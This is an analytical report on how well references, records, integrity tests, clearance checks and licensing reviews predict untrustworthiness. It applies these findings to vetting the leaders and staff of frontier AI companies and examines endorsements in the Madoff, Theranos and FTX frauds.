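A sensitive test seems like an obvious way to catch more spies, but spies are so rare that even a fairly good test accuses mostly innocent people. In its 2003 report on the polygraph, the National Research Council illustrated this with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of them spies. Suppose that a test catches 80% of the spies and wrongly flags 16% of everyone else:

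| | Spies | Other employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| Passed | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The agency would have to investigate about 1,600 flagged people, only 1 in 200 of whom would be a spy, and two of the ten spies would still have passed. With a stricter threshold, it might flag only 40 innocent people, but would perhaps catch just two of the spies.

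References would do worse as a test for spies. If they gave adverse information about 18% of spies (the rate for developed references in the 1996 study) and about 3% of other people, they would flag about two spies and 300 loyal employees. The 18% is probably too high, since friends are more likely to know about someone's drinking than about their espionage.

A test's flags are more often correct when the fault is more common. If 10 of 100 candidates for senior posts are untrustworthy, as in this report's earlier examples, a test with the same error rates flags 8 of them and about 14 trustworthy candidates. More than a third of those flagged are then untrustworthy, which would justify investigating them further but not rejecting them. A vetter should therefore use a weak test to decide where to investigate further, as PERSEREC's shorter reinvestigation does.

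Passing a test also adds less to our confidence in someone when the fault is rare. In the workforce of 10,000, the chance that a randomly chosen employee is loyal rises only from 99.9% to 99.98% after they pass, so a low rate of known betrayals is weak evidence of how well an agency's vetting works.

### Checks after appointment

The government used to reinvestigate people with top secret clearances about every five years. A person can become a security risk in that time, and Ames and Hanssen both began spying only after their agencies had hired them. Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018, replaces these reinvestigations with continuous vetting. Computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records, and an official investigates any alert that seems serious. The *Trusted Workforce Policy Index* includes February 2020 measures on how agencies should prepare for the change.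 The Defense Department finished enrolling its cleared workforce in 2021.

The reform has not removed character references or changed the standard for judging candidates. DCSA's *SF 86 Guide* (2025) still reminds candidates to update the contact details of "people who know you well". In 2026, judges still applied the 2017 guidelines, as in DOHA's *ISCR Case No. 24-01331*, which concerned personal conduct and psychological conditions.

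Continuous vetting is best at detecting events that leave a record, such as an arrest or a sudden debt. It might have drawn attention to Ames's finances sooner. It would probably have done less to expose Montes, who spied out of conviction and took almost no money. A leader who misleads directors in a private meeting also leaves no record in the databases it searches.

Nuclear power plants combine references with observation by colleagues. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule 10 CFR 73.56, plant operators must check the character and reputation of anyone who wants unescorted access by asking references whether the person is trustworthy and reliable. The references may not be close relatives or members of the applicant's household. Once someone has access, their co-workers must report any worrying behaviour.

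Excluding relatives makes sense if the aim is to avoid biased praise, but relatives may also know about problems. Investigators interviewed relatives in only 204 of the 1,028 cases from 1996. Relatives gave information about an issue in 53% of those 204 cases, a far higher rate than for either kind of reference. However, investigators may have chosen to interview relatives in cases where they expected to learn something.

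### Vetting the staff of AI companies

In June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed US national security agencies to help willing AI companies protect their most advanced models, including with personnel vetting. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) had already suggested giving AI developers wider access to government vetting programmes as part of a voluntary approach. They expected this approach to improve security less than binding standards would.

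*Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a 2026 Just Security article, proposes a more detailed plan, under which companies would keep hiring foreign employees and match the depth of vetting to the damage each person could do. Most would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of official watch lists. Those who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous weapons or hacking abilities would face a review of their foreign contacts. For the few who could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or disable its safeguards, companies could adapt the Security Executive Agent's guidelines and add a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

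State law is one obstacle to vetting. If a California employer hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate, it must disclose the investigation, get written permission and let the candidate ask for a copy of the report. Just Security cites Senate testimony that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the person it concerns. The article suggests the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. The company would then have to trust the recommendation without seeing the reasons for it, as it does with a confidential reference.

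The plan does not discuss chief executives or directors, and vetting based on access could easily miss them. A chief executive may never touch the weights but can order an engineer to release a model or remove a safeguard. Some leaders will need clearances anyway, because a company that wants to do classified work must normally have its most senior manager cleared. But it can often leave other directors without clearances if it keeps them away from classified information. The government exempts some of its most powerful people from the 2017 guidelines, including the president, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices.

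Extending clearances to every AI leader would help with some risks. An investigation might reveal that a director has undisclosed foreign investments or debts that would make them easy to pressure. It would also force leaders to answer detailed questions, with penalties for lying, which is how most of the issues in the 1996 study came to light.

Security clearance vetting mainly addresses the risk that someone will betray secrets, but the people who control frontier AI could abuse their power without leaking anything. The guidelines do cover a pattern of dishonesty or rule violations, and breaking a written commitment made to an employer as a condition of employment. A chief executive who repeatedly misled a board could therefore fail. Breaking a company's public promise, for example to delay a dangerous model, would not normally count, because the promise is not a personal commitment to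 an employer.

An investigator would also have to discover the deception. The standard interviews with supervisors and co-workers offer the best chance, since a chief executive's supervisors are the directors. The directors could describe times the chief executive had misled them, but only if they had found out.

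## Past conduct, integrity tests and licensing reviews as predictors

A board that doubts the people vouching for a candidate can check whether the candidate has broken rules before, or give the candidate a test designed to measure honesty. Some professions review the character of everyone who applies to join. Researchers have tested whether several of these methods predict later misconduct, which they have rarely done for references.

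### Financial advisers with a record

American financial advisers must disclose customer complaints, regulatory actions and criminal cases, and FINRA, an industry regulator, publishes these disclosures. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used them to follow all 1.2 million people registered as advisers between 2005 and 2015. They counted only six of the 23 types of disclosure as misconduct, including settled customer disputes and final penalties from a regulator. They left out personal bankruptcies, unresolved complaints and complaints the adviser had defeated.

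About 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct. In a typical year, about 3% of those advisers had a new case against them, compared with 0.6% of all advisers. This fivefold difference held when Egan and colleagues compared advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year. Still, about 97% of advisers with a record had no new case in a given year. Only 27% of those with a record had two or more cases in total, though Egan and colleagues would expect 2% if misconduct were random.

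An adviser's chance of a new case also fell over time, from 11% in the year after an earlier case to about 4% in the fifth year and 1.5% in the ninth. The first figure may be too high, because one offence can lead to disclosures in several years. Repeated disclosures are less likely to explain the ninth-year risk, which was still two and a half times the average.

These figures imply that a record is about five times as common among advisers who will have a new case in the next year as among those who won't. Suppose records were equally informative about candidates for a senior post, and 1 in 10 of those candidates were untrustworthy. Finding a record would then lower a vetter's confidence that a candidate is trustworthy from 90% to 64%, while finding none would raise it only to 93%. A clean record is weak reassurance because roughly two-thirds of the advisers with a new case in any year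 had no earlier one.

Correlation understates how well records predict new cases. The correlation between having a record and having a new case within a year is only about 0.09, compared with the standard 0.26 for references and job performance. But new cases are so rare that the correlation for records could not exceed 0.28 even if every new offender had one. Likelihood ratios are a better guide when the outcome is rare and serious.

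A bad record is also less informative when most people in the profession have one. Egan and colleagues note that about 1% of American doctors face a malpractice case each year, similar to the rate of misconduct among financial advisers. But more than half of all doctors eventually face one, so a single case is weak evidence about a doctor, while misconduct by advisers is concentrated in a small minority.

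A new job is poor evidence that an adviser has reformed. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, and 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. They tended to go to firms that already employed more people with misconduct records. Advisers were more than twice as likely to commit misconduct if their firm's executives and officers had records. Those executives may have tolerated misconduct or hired people inclined to it. Either would be a reason to check the past of anyone who will run a company.

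### Police officers fired by an earlier department

Being fired is a cruder record, because departments fire people for many reasons. Grunwald and Rappaport (2020), in *The Wandering Officer*, studied 98,000 full-time officers at almost 500 Florida agencies over 30 years. In an average year, about 3% of the state's officers had previously been fired from a police job.

Police departments fired 18.4% of the officers they had hired straight after another department fired them, compared with 8.7% of experienced officers with no earlier firing and 10.5% of officers in their first police job. When Grunwald and Rappaport compared each previously fired officer with others hired within 50 miles and 90 days, the rates were 18.6% and 10.8%. Previously fired officers were therefore roughly twice as likely to be fired, but more than four-fifths of them had not been fired again by the end of the study.

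Officers who had been fired earlier in their careers but had since left another police job voluntarily fell in between, at 14.7%. A period of acceptable conduct therefore reduces the concern but does not remove it. Closer supervision of these officers could explain some of the remaining difference. But Grunwald and Rappaport stress how hard it is to fire a police officer, so some misconduct probably never led to a firing.

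Records of past conduct help only if employers read them. An Ohio police department let an officer resign after what it called a "dangerous loss of composure" during firearms training. The Cleveland police hired him without reviewing his personnel file, and he later shot and killed twelve-year-old Tamir Rice.

Employers can also read a record and ignore it. A drug task force in Texas hired an undercover officer even though its background check had described him as a discipline problem. His mostly uncorroborated testimony helped convict most of the people arrested in a 1999 raid on the town of Tulia. After his credibility collapsed, the governor pardoned the defendants.

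### Executives with legal infractions

The closest evidence on people who run companies comes from Davidson, Dey and Smith (2014), in *Executives’ ‘Off-the-Job’ Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*. They obtained background checks on chief executives and finance chiefs at about 110 companies with fraudulent accounts, and at similar companies without known fraud. The checks covered legal infractions outside work, from drug charges to speeding, though most were traffic violations. Executives with an infraction were more likely to have been named by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for fraudulent reporting.

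Davidson and colleagues interpret infractions as signs of disregard for the law and weak self-control. This is plausible, but that doesn't mean a board should reject anyone with a speeding ticket. The researchers deliberately included far more fraudulent companies than a random sample would contain, so their data cannot directly show how likely an executive with an infraction is to commit fraud. If 1 in 100 executives would commit fraud, and an infraction tripled the odds, about 97 of every 100 executives with an infraction would still never do so.

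The SEC also misses some frauds, and it may investigate some kinds of executives more readily than others. Davidson and colleagues tested for this problem in several ways and their results held, but the samples were small because background checks are expensive.

Davidson and colleagues also found that executives who owned expensive cars, boats or houses were no more likely to commit fraud themselves. But when a chief executive had such possessions, the company was more likely to make accounting errors and other insiders were more likely to commit fraud. Both differences grew the longer the chief executive stayed. The researchers suggest that frugal chief executives enforce tighter controls. A board that asks only whether a candidate is personally honest could therefore miss the risk that the candidate will fail to control others.

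Most founders of AI companies have not worked in a profession that publishes its members' misconduct. Suppose a vetter could find a damaging record for 5% of untrustworthy founders and 1% of trustworthy ones. Finding a record would lower the vetter's confidence that a founder is trustworthy from 90% to 64%, the same drop as if founders' records were as informative as those of financial advisers. Finding none would raise it only to 90.4%, because hardly anyone keeps such records and the vetter would also find nothing on 95% of untrustworthy founders.

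### Integrity tests

Some employers give applicants a written test of honesty. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992) describes two kinds. Overt tests ask directly about dishonesty, for example whether a company should dismiss someone for taking small items home, and some ask whether the applicant has ever stolen from an employer. Personality-based tests disguise their purpose and ask about habits and attitudes that may reveal whether someone is reliable, careful and willing to follow rules. Ones and colleagues think these tests mostly measure conscientiousness.

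Researchers disagree about how well integrity tests predict job performance. Ones and colleagues pooled 665 correlations from 576,464 data points and estimated a validity of 0.41 for supervisors' ratings of performance. In 2012, Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues pooled 104 studies and estimated only 0.15, or 0.18 with a correction for range restriction. Integrity tests predict performance about as well as tests of job knowledge if the higher figure is right, but no better than an unstructured interview if the lower one is.

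The disagreement is largely about which studies to trust. Ones and colleagues contacted the publishers of all the tests they could identify and included unpublished reports. Van Iddekinge and colleagues excluded many studies whose methods they considered inadequate. Even among the studies they kept, validity for job performance was 0.27 in those by test publishers and 0.12 in those by other researchers. Publishers profit from high figures, so this gap is a reason for caution. But Ones and colleagues replied that the newer analysis had left out too much relevant evidence, and the dispute remains unresolved.

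The results for counterproductive work behaviour matter more to a vetter concerned with honesty. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a validity of 0.32 overall, but 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct and 0.15 when the evidence came from employers' records. The self-report figure is probably too high, because someone who admits to theft on an integrity test will also tend to admit to it in a survey. The figure from employers' records is probably too low, because employers never discover much of the misconduct.

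Suppose that integrity tests predicted untrustworthiness in leaders equally well, and that 1 in 10 candidates was untrustworthy. Under the same bell-curve assumption as for references, the figures from records and from all studies give these results:

| Validity | Confidence after a top-half score | Confidence after a score in the lowest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 92% | 85% |
| 0.32 | 94% | 77% |

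A low score, like a poor reference, would justify more investigation. A good score would add about as much confidence as a good reference, but from a source the candidate had not chosen.

It is unclear whether either figure applies to serious dishonesty. In studies that tested applicants and later measured misconduct without self-reports, Ones and colleagues found that the tests predicted disruptive behaviour in general better than theft alone. Disruptive behaviour includes lateness and unexplained absence, which are weak evidence of whether a finance chief would falsify accounts.

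Applicants can also fake their answers. Overt tests are easy to see through, and even disguised ones usually have answers that make the applicant look more responsible. Studies of real applicants still found positive validities, but Ones and colleagues suspected that validity would be lower in complex jobs, because people who hold them may be better at faking and their dishonesty may be harder to detect.

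Leading an AI company is an extreme case of such a job. Nobody seems to have validated an integrity test on chief executives. Candidates also have strong reasons to prepare for one and can afford a coach.

### The bar's review of character

American lawyers must show good moral character before they can practise. Levin (2023) describes the review in *Rhode Was Right (About Character and Fitness)*. Many states use a 36-page form with 45 questions, many with several parts. If an answer worries the bar examiners, they may investigate further, interview the applicant and occasionally hold a formal hearing. The applicant bears the burden of proving good character, much as doubts in a security clearance case count against the candidate.

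Examiners hardly ever refuse anyone on these grounds. In the 1980s they rejected about 0.2% of applicants. In the three states whose recent reports gave a figure, they refused two applicants in total.

References do little to help bar examiners decide whom to admit. Deborah Rhode, a legal scholar who studied bar admissions in the 1980s, wrote that virtually all applicants could produce the required references. The examiners she interviewed said that comments from employers rarely or almost never helped. Vetters should expect this when candidates choose their own referees and need only a few.

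The best evidence on whether the rest of the review works comes from Connecticut. *The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry* (Levin, Zozula and Siegelman, 2015) compared what 1,343 applicants had disclosed with their later disciplinary records. The applicants joined the bar between 1989 and 1992, and the study followed them until 2009. The sample included nearly all the lawyers from those years who were later disciplined and a random selection of the rest. About 2.4% of all lawyers admitted in those years were disciplined.

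The first two columns below use figures from Levin (2015), *The Folly of Expecting Evil*. The last column combines them with the overall rate of 2.4%.

| On the bar application | Lawyers who later faced discipline | Lawyers who did not | Chance of later discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue credit accounts | 23.8% | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| Criminal conviction | 5.6% | 2.1% | 6% |
| Suspended driving licence | 13.1% | 5.4% | 6% |
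| Psychological diagnosis or treatment | 4.1% | 1.9% | 5% |
| Law school ranked in the bottom half | 59% | 36.8% | 4% |

An applicant with overdue accounts was about three times as likely as the average applicant to be disciplined later, but more than nine in ten of them were never disciplined. Refusing them all would have excluded many good lawyers, and three-quarters of those later disciplined would still have been admitted. The effects shrank when the researchers controlled for other differences between applicants. A criminal conviction then added only about one percentage point to the risk of discipline, an increase that could have been due to chance.

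The researchers also combined all the information in a statistical model, which correctly identified only two of the 145 disciplined lawyers whose files they could find. This was a demanding test, because the model predicted discipline only for applicants whose estimated risk was above 50%, and very few applicants have a risk that high. A lower threshold would have identified more of the 145, but would also have flagged many people who were never disciplined.

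Some of the remaining links may have little to do with character. Levin notes that graduates of lower-ranked law schools more often work alone or in small firms. Such lawyers are more likely to face discipline, sometimes for neglecting cases or failing to return calls when they have too little office support. Applicants from poorer families may also have more debt and fewer chances to join a large firm.

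The Connecticut study cannot show how well a complete history would predict misconduct. None of the files mentioned discipline for academic cheating, although many students admit to cheating. Disciplinary bodies also miss a lot of misconduct, such as overcharging clients. The few applicants the bar refused might have done serious harm, and the prospect of a review may have deterred others from studying law.

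Other studies of lawyers are less informative. A Minnesota study of 52 disciplined lawyers reported that applicants with a troubled history were four times as likely to commit misconduct, but one of the researchers later acknowledged that it was small and unscientific. Informal tracking in Michigan showed no link.

In Florida, 10 of 44 lawyers admitted on conditions in 1998 and 1999, mostly because of mental health problems or substance abuse, later faced discipline. That rate is far higher than Connecticut's. But the bar was monitoring these lawyers, and it punished some merely for missing a drug test.

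### What supervisors and application forms can reveal

Research on doctors is more encouraging for vetters who want to learn from people who know a candidate. Levin cites Maxine Papadakis and colleagues' study of 235 medical graduates whom state boards later disciplined. They were much more likely than other graduates to have behaved unprofessionally as students, according to supervisors' written comments. Poor grades in the first two years were less strongly associated with discipline.

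These comments resemble references in some ways, but they described behaviour, and supervisors wrote them during training, when they had recently observed the student and no employer was asking for a recommendation. A board might therefore learn more about a candidate from an old appraisal or complaint than from a letter the same supervisor writes years later as a favour.

Even this evidence identifies few future offenders with any confidence. In a second study by Papadakis and colleagues, hospital doctors with low ratings for professionalism during their training were nearly twice as likely as others to face discipline, but most doctors with low ratings never faced it. The researchers called unprofessional behaviour during training "a weak signal for the rare event of disciplinary action".

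How candidates describe their past can be informative too. Levin cites research that compared police recruits' answers about past crimes and drug use with other evidence. Recruits who had left things out or contradicted themselves were more likely to face discipline later. A vetter can look for similar omissions in a founder's account of why a co-founder left or how an earlier company failed. An omission may be an honest mistake, so the candidate should have a chance to explain it.

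### What character reviews cost

A review at the start of a career must predict conduct years ahead. In Connecticut, an average of 10.7 years passed between a lawyer's admission and the complaint that led to discipline. Rhode wrote that the bar's review came "both too early and too late". Most applicants had not yet faced the pressures of practice but had already spent years and a lot of money on training, which made them hard to refuse. A candidate to lead an AI company has usually faced such pressures, so a vetter has more relevant conduct to examine.

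The bar's review also burdens many people who are eventually admitted. Some applicants lose job opportunities while they wait, or have to explain the delay to an employer. Questions about mental health can deter law students from seeking treatment. Questions about arrests may disadvantage poor and non-white applicants, whom the police and courts often treat worse than others.

Vague standards let prejudice affect decisions. State bars tightened their character tests in the early twentieth century partly to keep out immigrants, and the tests have also excluded people for their politics and private lives. In 2018, Washington's supreme court unanimously overturned a refusal to admit Tara Simmons, a former prisoner who had rebuilt her life, to the bar. The court compared her with a man with a similar history whom the board had admitted, and found no sufficient basis apart from gender for distinguishing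 their attitudes to their past.

A licensing review can penalise honesty. Abby Padlock applied to the Wisconsin bar after a marijuana conviction. When a board member questioned her, she admitted an earlier drug deal for which she had never been prosecuted. The board held this against her, among other things. The state's supreme court reversed the board's decision in 2021, noting that a duty to volunteer such conduct would disadvantage honest applicants.

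The court also criticised the board for discounting testimony from professors who knew Padlock well. So the case is a warning against ignoring character witnesses altogether, especially those who know about a candidate's past and can describe what the candidate has done since.

### References that British banks must give

Britain has tried to make references more useful by taking the choice of referee away from the candidate. Since March 2017, a bank filling a senior post, or certain other posts in which someone could do serious harm, has had to ask the candidate's employers from the previous six years for a regulatory reference. A former employer that is also a regulated firm must report specified misconduct, including breaches of the regulators' conduct rules that led to disciplinary action. It must also report any finding that the person was not fit and proper for their post. It may have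 to report serious misconduct from more than six years ago, and to correct its reference if it later learns something important.

The reference is used in the fit-and-proper test that candidates for these posts must pass. Regulators approve the most senior managers before they start, and banks must reassess them every year.

This system addresses two of the main weaknesses of ordinary references. Candidates cannot leave out an employer who would criticise them, and the employer cannot stay silent to avoid an argument. But the strongest evidence usually depends on a formal finding. If an employer lets someone leave before investigating a complaint, the next employer may learn little. Some founders also have no former employer to ask.

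Mandatory references can also do lasting harm if they are wrong. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords considered a reference that an insurance company had written under earlier regulatory rules. The reference portrayed a former salesman as dishonest, though the trial judge had found that he was not. The Lords ruled that employers must take reasonable care when writing references. This gives employers a reason to check damaging claims but may also make them more guarded.

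It is unknown whether regulatory references predict misconduct. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, most firms said that the wider regime had improved behaviour. This is useful evidence about how managers see the rules, but the firms had an interest in giving their regulator a favourable answer. A stronger test would compare people's references with their conduct in their next jobs.

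### Casino licensing

Casino regulators rely more on an applicant's financial records than on what other people say about the applicant. Nevada and New Jersey tightened their licensing rules to keep organised crime out of casinos, where hidden owners could take a share of the profits. People who want to own or run a casino must disclose their income, assets, debts and business partners in detail. Investigators then check these disclosures against bank records, tax returns and other documents to find out where the money came from.

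The applicant bears the burden of proof. Nevada requires applicants to show good character, honesty and integrity, while New Jersey requires clear and convincing evidence. A regulator can therefore refuse an applicant with unexplained finances without having to prove that they broke the law.

This makes it harder for applicants to benefit from secrecy, but investigations can take many months, applicants usually pay for them, and the records they hand over reveal a great deal about their private affairs. An honest person with complicated finances or missing records may fail, and Nevada gives applicants little chance to challenge a refusal in court.

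Evidence on outcomes is scarce here too. Organised crime lost much of its influence over Nevada's casinos, but federal prosecutions and the arrival of large public companies also contributed. No study seems to have compared investigators' findings about successful applicants with how those applicants later behaved.

The method is well suited to finding undisclosed investors or side deals, such as a director's secret stake in one of the company's suppliers. Like continuous vetting, it would do much less to reveal that a chief executive lies to colleagues.

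## What endorsements were worth in the Madoff, Theranos and FTX frauds

Casino investigators trace an applicant's money no matter who vouches for the applicant. Few people investigated Bernard Madoff, Elizabeth Holmes or Sam Bankman-Fried in a similar way. Madoff claimed to be trading shares for his clients but was paying them with other clients' money. Holmes deceived investors in Theranos, her blood-testing company. Bankman-Fried took billions of dollars that customers had deposited at FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange. All three had eminent supporters, most of them apparently sincere. To judge what their support was worth, we can ask who the supporters were, what they could observe, what they stood to gain and what evidence contradicted them.

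### Madoff

Madoff had been chairman of the Nasdaq stock market and sat on advisory committees of the SEC, the US markets regulator (WBUR, 2009). Many clients came to him through friends, country clubs and charities. He often seemed reluctant to take new money, which made an introduction feel like a favour. Other investors came through feeder funds, which pool clients' money and pass it to another manager.

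A friend who recommended Madoff could truthfully report years of steady profits on paper and prompt payment of every withdrawal. Early investors in a Ponzi scheme have the same experience, because later investors' money pays for their withdrawals. Until the money runs out, a fraudster of this kind has as many satisfied clients as an honest manager, so clients' recommendations barely help to tell the two apart (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

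The feeder funds could have found out more, but they earned large fees by not doing so. Fairfield Greenwich, one of the largest, placed about $7.2 billion with Madoff. It charged 1% of assets and 20% of gains, according to InvestmentNews' *Firms colluded with Madoff, Galvin charges*. If Madoff reported a 10% gain for the year, those fees would come to about $216 million. Massachusetts accused Fairfield of neglecting basic checks, such as getting the names of the firms on the other side of Madoff's trades, and of letting Madoff coach its officials before an SEC inquiry. Fairfield replied that regulators and every other investor had missed the fraud too, and that its own employees had lost money. ABC News' *Madoff feeder fund settles with Massachusetts* reported that Fairfield settled for $8 million without admitting or denying wrongdoing.

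Harry Markopolos detected the fraud without needing anyone's opinion of Madoff. He worked for a rival investment firm in Boston, which asked him to copy Madoff's strategy. Madoff said he bought shares in 30 to 35 large American companies and used options, a type of financial contract, to limit his losses. In *Testimony of Harry Markopolos*, Markopolos (2009) told Congress that he suspected fraud within five minutes of reading a one-page description of the fund and proved it mathematically in less than four hours.

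Madoff had reported a loss in only 3 of 87 months, while the S&P 500 share index had fallen in 28. Markopolos would have accepted a correlation of 0.3 to 0.6 between the fund's returns and the index, but it was 0.06. He also looked up the number of index options in the *Wall Street Journal* and found that there weren't enough for Madoff to be doing what he said. Markopolos could tell that Madoff was lying about how he made money, but not yet whether he was running a Ponzi scheme or making real profits by illegally trading ahead of his brokerage customers' orders.

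Markopolos took his analysis to the SEC in 2000 and later sent longer versions. His was one of six substantial complaints about Madoff that the SEC received between 1992 and 2008, according to *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009). Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, found that its staff had conducted two investigations and three examinations without confirming Madoff's trades with an independent party. One team drafted a letter asking for trading data but did not send it because they thought the reply would take too long to read. The reply would have contained very little data because Madoff was not making the trades. In another examination, an institution that Madoff said he used to clear his trades reported no activity in the account, and nobody followed up.

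Madoff's standing helped him most with junior examiners. SEC Inspector General David Kotz told a Senate hearing that Madoff sat with them for hours, dropped names and said he was on the shortlist to be the next head of the SEC (Senate Banking Committee, *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure*, 2010). The examiners accepted his implausible answers. Kotz looked for corruption or interference from senior officials and found no evidence of either.

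SEC staff were much more sceptical of Markopolos than of Madoff. Markopolos had never worked for Madoff and might have wanted a reward. Kotz pointed out that Markopolos could have claimed one only for exposing illegal trading, which Markopolos thought less likely than a Ponzi scheme. The staff formed impressions of both men's motives when they could have checked Madoff's trades.

The SEC's examinations then became endorsements themselves, and Madoff mentioned them to hesitant investors. One hedge fund professional told Kotz he had been sure that Madoff was not running a Ponzi scheme, because he had seen Markopolos's complaint and assumed the SEC would investigate it properly. He treated the SEC as an independent source, but it had mostly relied on Madoff's word. Several private firms, which could not compel Madoff to provide anything, had decided against investing because of the same warning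 signs that the SEC dismissed.

Madoff confessed in December 2008, after the financial crisis led clients to ask for more money than he had. Prosecutors estimated investors' losses at $13 billion to $65 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff’s lies weren’t scrutinized*. Markopolos had detected the fraud through arithmetic eight years earlier, but that did not stop Madoff. In the House Financial Services Committee's *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures* (2009), Markopolos testified that the SEC would never have caught Madoff, who "had to run out of money first".

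### Theranos

Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, when she was 19, and later said its technology could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. By 2014 her directors included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, a former defense secretary, William Perry, and a retired general, James Mattis. Another director, the former senator Bill Frist, had been a surgeon, but hardly anyone on the board knew much about running a laboratory.

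These directors probably judged correctly that Holmes was determined, persuasive and devoted to her company, but they couldn't tell from board meetings whether a patient's potassium result was right. Mattis testified at Holmes's trial that he had relied mainly on her for information about the technology. He received $150,000 a year as a director, but had also invested about $85,000 of his own money, so he had a reason to care whether she was telling the truth.

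Some of the endorsements that investors saw were not real. Holmes added the logos of two drug companies, Pfizer and Schering-Plough, to favourable reports that Theranos had written itself. Investors could have checked Pfizer's opinion by calling the company. At her trial, Holmes admitted adding the logos but testified that she only meant to show that the companies had worked with Theranos.

People in Theranos's laboratory knew much more than the company's board. The laboratory's former director, Adam Rosendorff, became a key prosecution witness, according to Fortune (2022). Two junior employees, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, saw the company's machines fail quality checks. Tyler Shultz complained to Holmes in 2014 and also told his grandfather, the board member George Shultz. George Shultz had already put his reputation behind Holmes, and he believed her over his grandson's first-hand account.

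Cheung later wrote to the federal agency that inspects laboratories. In October 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* published John Carreyrou's first article about Theranos, which drew on information from former employees. A few months later, federal inspectors reported that problems at one of the company's laboratories put patients in immediate jeopardy. Theranos eventually voided two years of results from its machines.

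Theranos's accounts were as revealing as its test results. In 2018 the SEC alleged that Holmes had told investors to expect more than $100 million in revenue for 2014, when the company took in little more than $100,000. She settled without admitting or denying the allegations. In January 2022 a jury convicted her on three counts of wire fraud and one of conspiracy, but not on the charges that concerned patients, Law & Crime reported. She had denied intending to deceive anyone.

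### FTX

FTX raised more than $1.8 billion from investors. Athletes and actors appeared in its advertisements, and Bill Clinton and Tony Blair joined Bankman-Fried on stage at a conference in 2022. Sequoia Capital, a leading venture capital firm, invested about $214 million and later said it had examined FTX rigorously. An admiring profile on Sequoia's website described how Bankman-Fried played a computer game while pitching to the firm's partners by video, and how they cheered him on in a group chat. None of these people could see that his trading firm, Alameda Research, was spending FTX customers' deposits.

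Bankman-Fried's reputation for goodness came largely from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how people can do the most good with their money and time. Will MacAskill, a philosopher and the movement's best-known figure, met him in 2013 and persuaded him to earn a lot of money and give it away. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. Musk asked, "You vouch for him?" and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

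TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* includes that exchange, which became public in a lawsuit. MacAskill added that Bankman-Fried was very dedicated to humanity's long-term future, a claim about his aims rather than his honesty. In another message from the lawsuit, Musk asked a banker whether Bankman-Fried really had $3 billion readily available, which a bank could have answered without knowing anything about his character.

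Some of Bankman-Fried's earliest colleagues, however, had come to distrust him. Effective altruists had provided Alameda's first funding and most of its first staff. In April 2018 the rest of its management team, including its co-founder Tara Mac Aulay, asked him to resign as chief executive. In a document they had prepared, they accused him of misreporting numbers and not telling investors about poor results, and wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". Naia Bouscal, a former engineer at Alameda, told TIME that the firm had no clear record of its trades and did not know how much money it had. Bankman-Fried refused, so the four other managers left, along with about half of the 30 employees.

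Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill and two more of the movement's leaders, Nick Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, according to four people who knew about the conversations. TIME's sources said leaders played down the warnings as typical start-up squabbles or as one person's word against another's. In an email TIME reviewed, someone who had raised the matter with MacAskill wrote that he had dismissed it as "rumor". MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions because an independent investigation was under way, and Karnofsky did not respond. Bankman-Fried left the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019, and the centre did not tell TIME why. The centre's parent organization later reported that the investigation had found no evidence that its staff or trustees knew about the fraud.

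The warnings had weaknesses. The people who gave them had just lost a power struggle, and some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of earlier disputes. Nobody predicted a crime, and nobody who left in 2018 could have seen the misuse of deposits at FTX, which did not open until 2019. But the people who gave the warnings had given up their jobs, which is a much bigger sacrifice than writing a letter.

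Suppose that 20% of dishonest founders, but only 2% of honest ones, would drive their whole management team to resign while accusing them of lying. A vetter who was 90% confident that a founder was honest should then drop to 47% after learning of such a resignation. If 10% of honest founders provoked one, the vetter's confidence should fall only to 82%. Either figure would justify asking to see Alameda's accounts before recommending Bankman-Fried to anyone, though not calling him a criminal.

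By 2022 the movement had a lot to lose by asking questions about Bankman-Fried. In less than nine months, his FTX Future Fund, which Beckstead ran, gave more than $160 million to the movement's causes. About $33 million of that went to organizations connected with MacAskill, though not to MacAskill himself. But someone who believes a donor's money will help protect future generations may find it even harder to doubt the donor than someone who hopes to get rich. One early Alameda employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's influence in the movement also discouraged people from speaking out, especially those who hoped to work in it.

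FTX's collapse began on 2 November 2022, when the news site CoinDesk published details of a leaked balance sheet from Alameda. It listed $14.6 billion of assets, about $5.8 billion of which was in FTT, a digital token that FTX had created. After the head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that Binance would sell its FTT, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX, which filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

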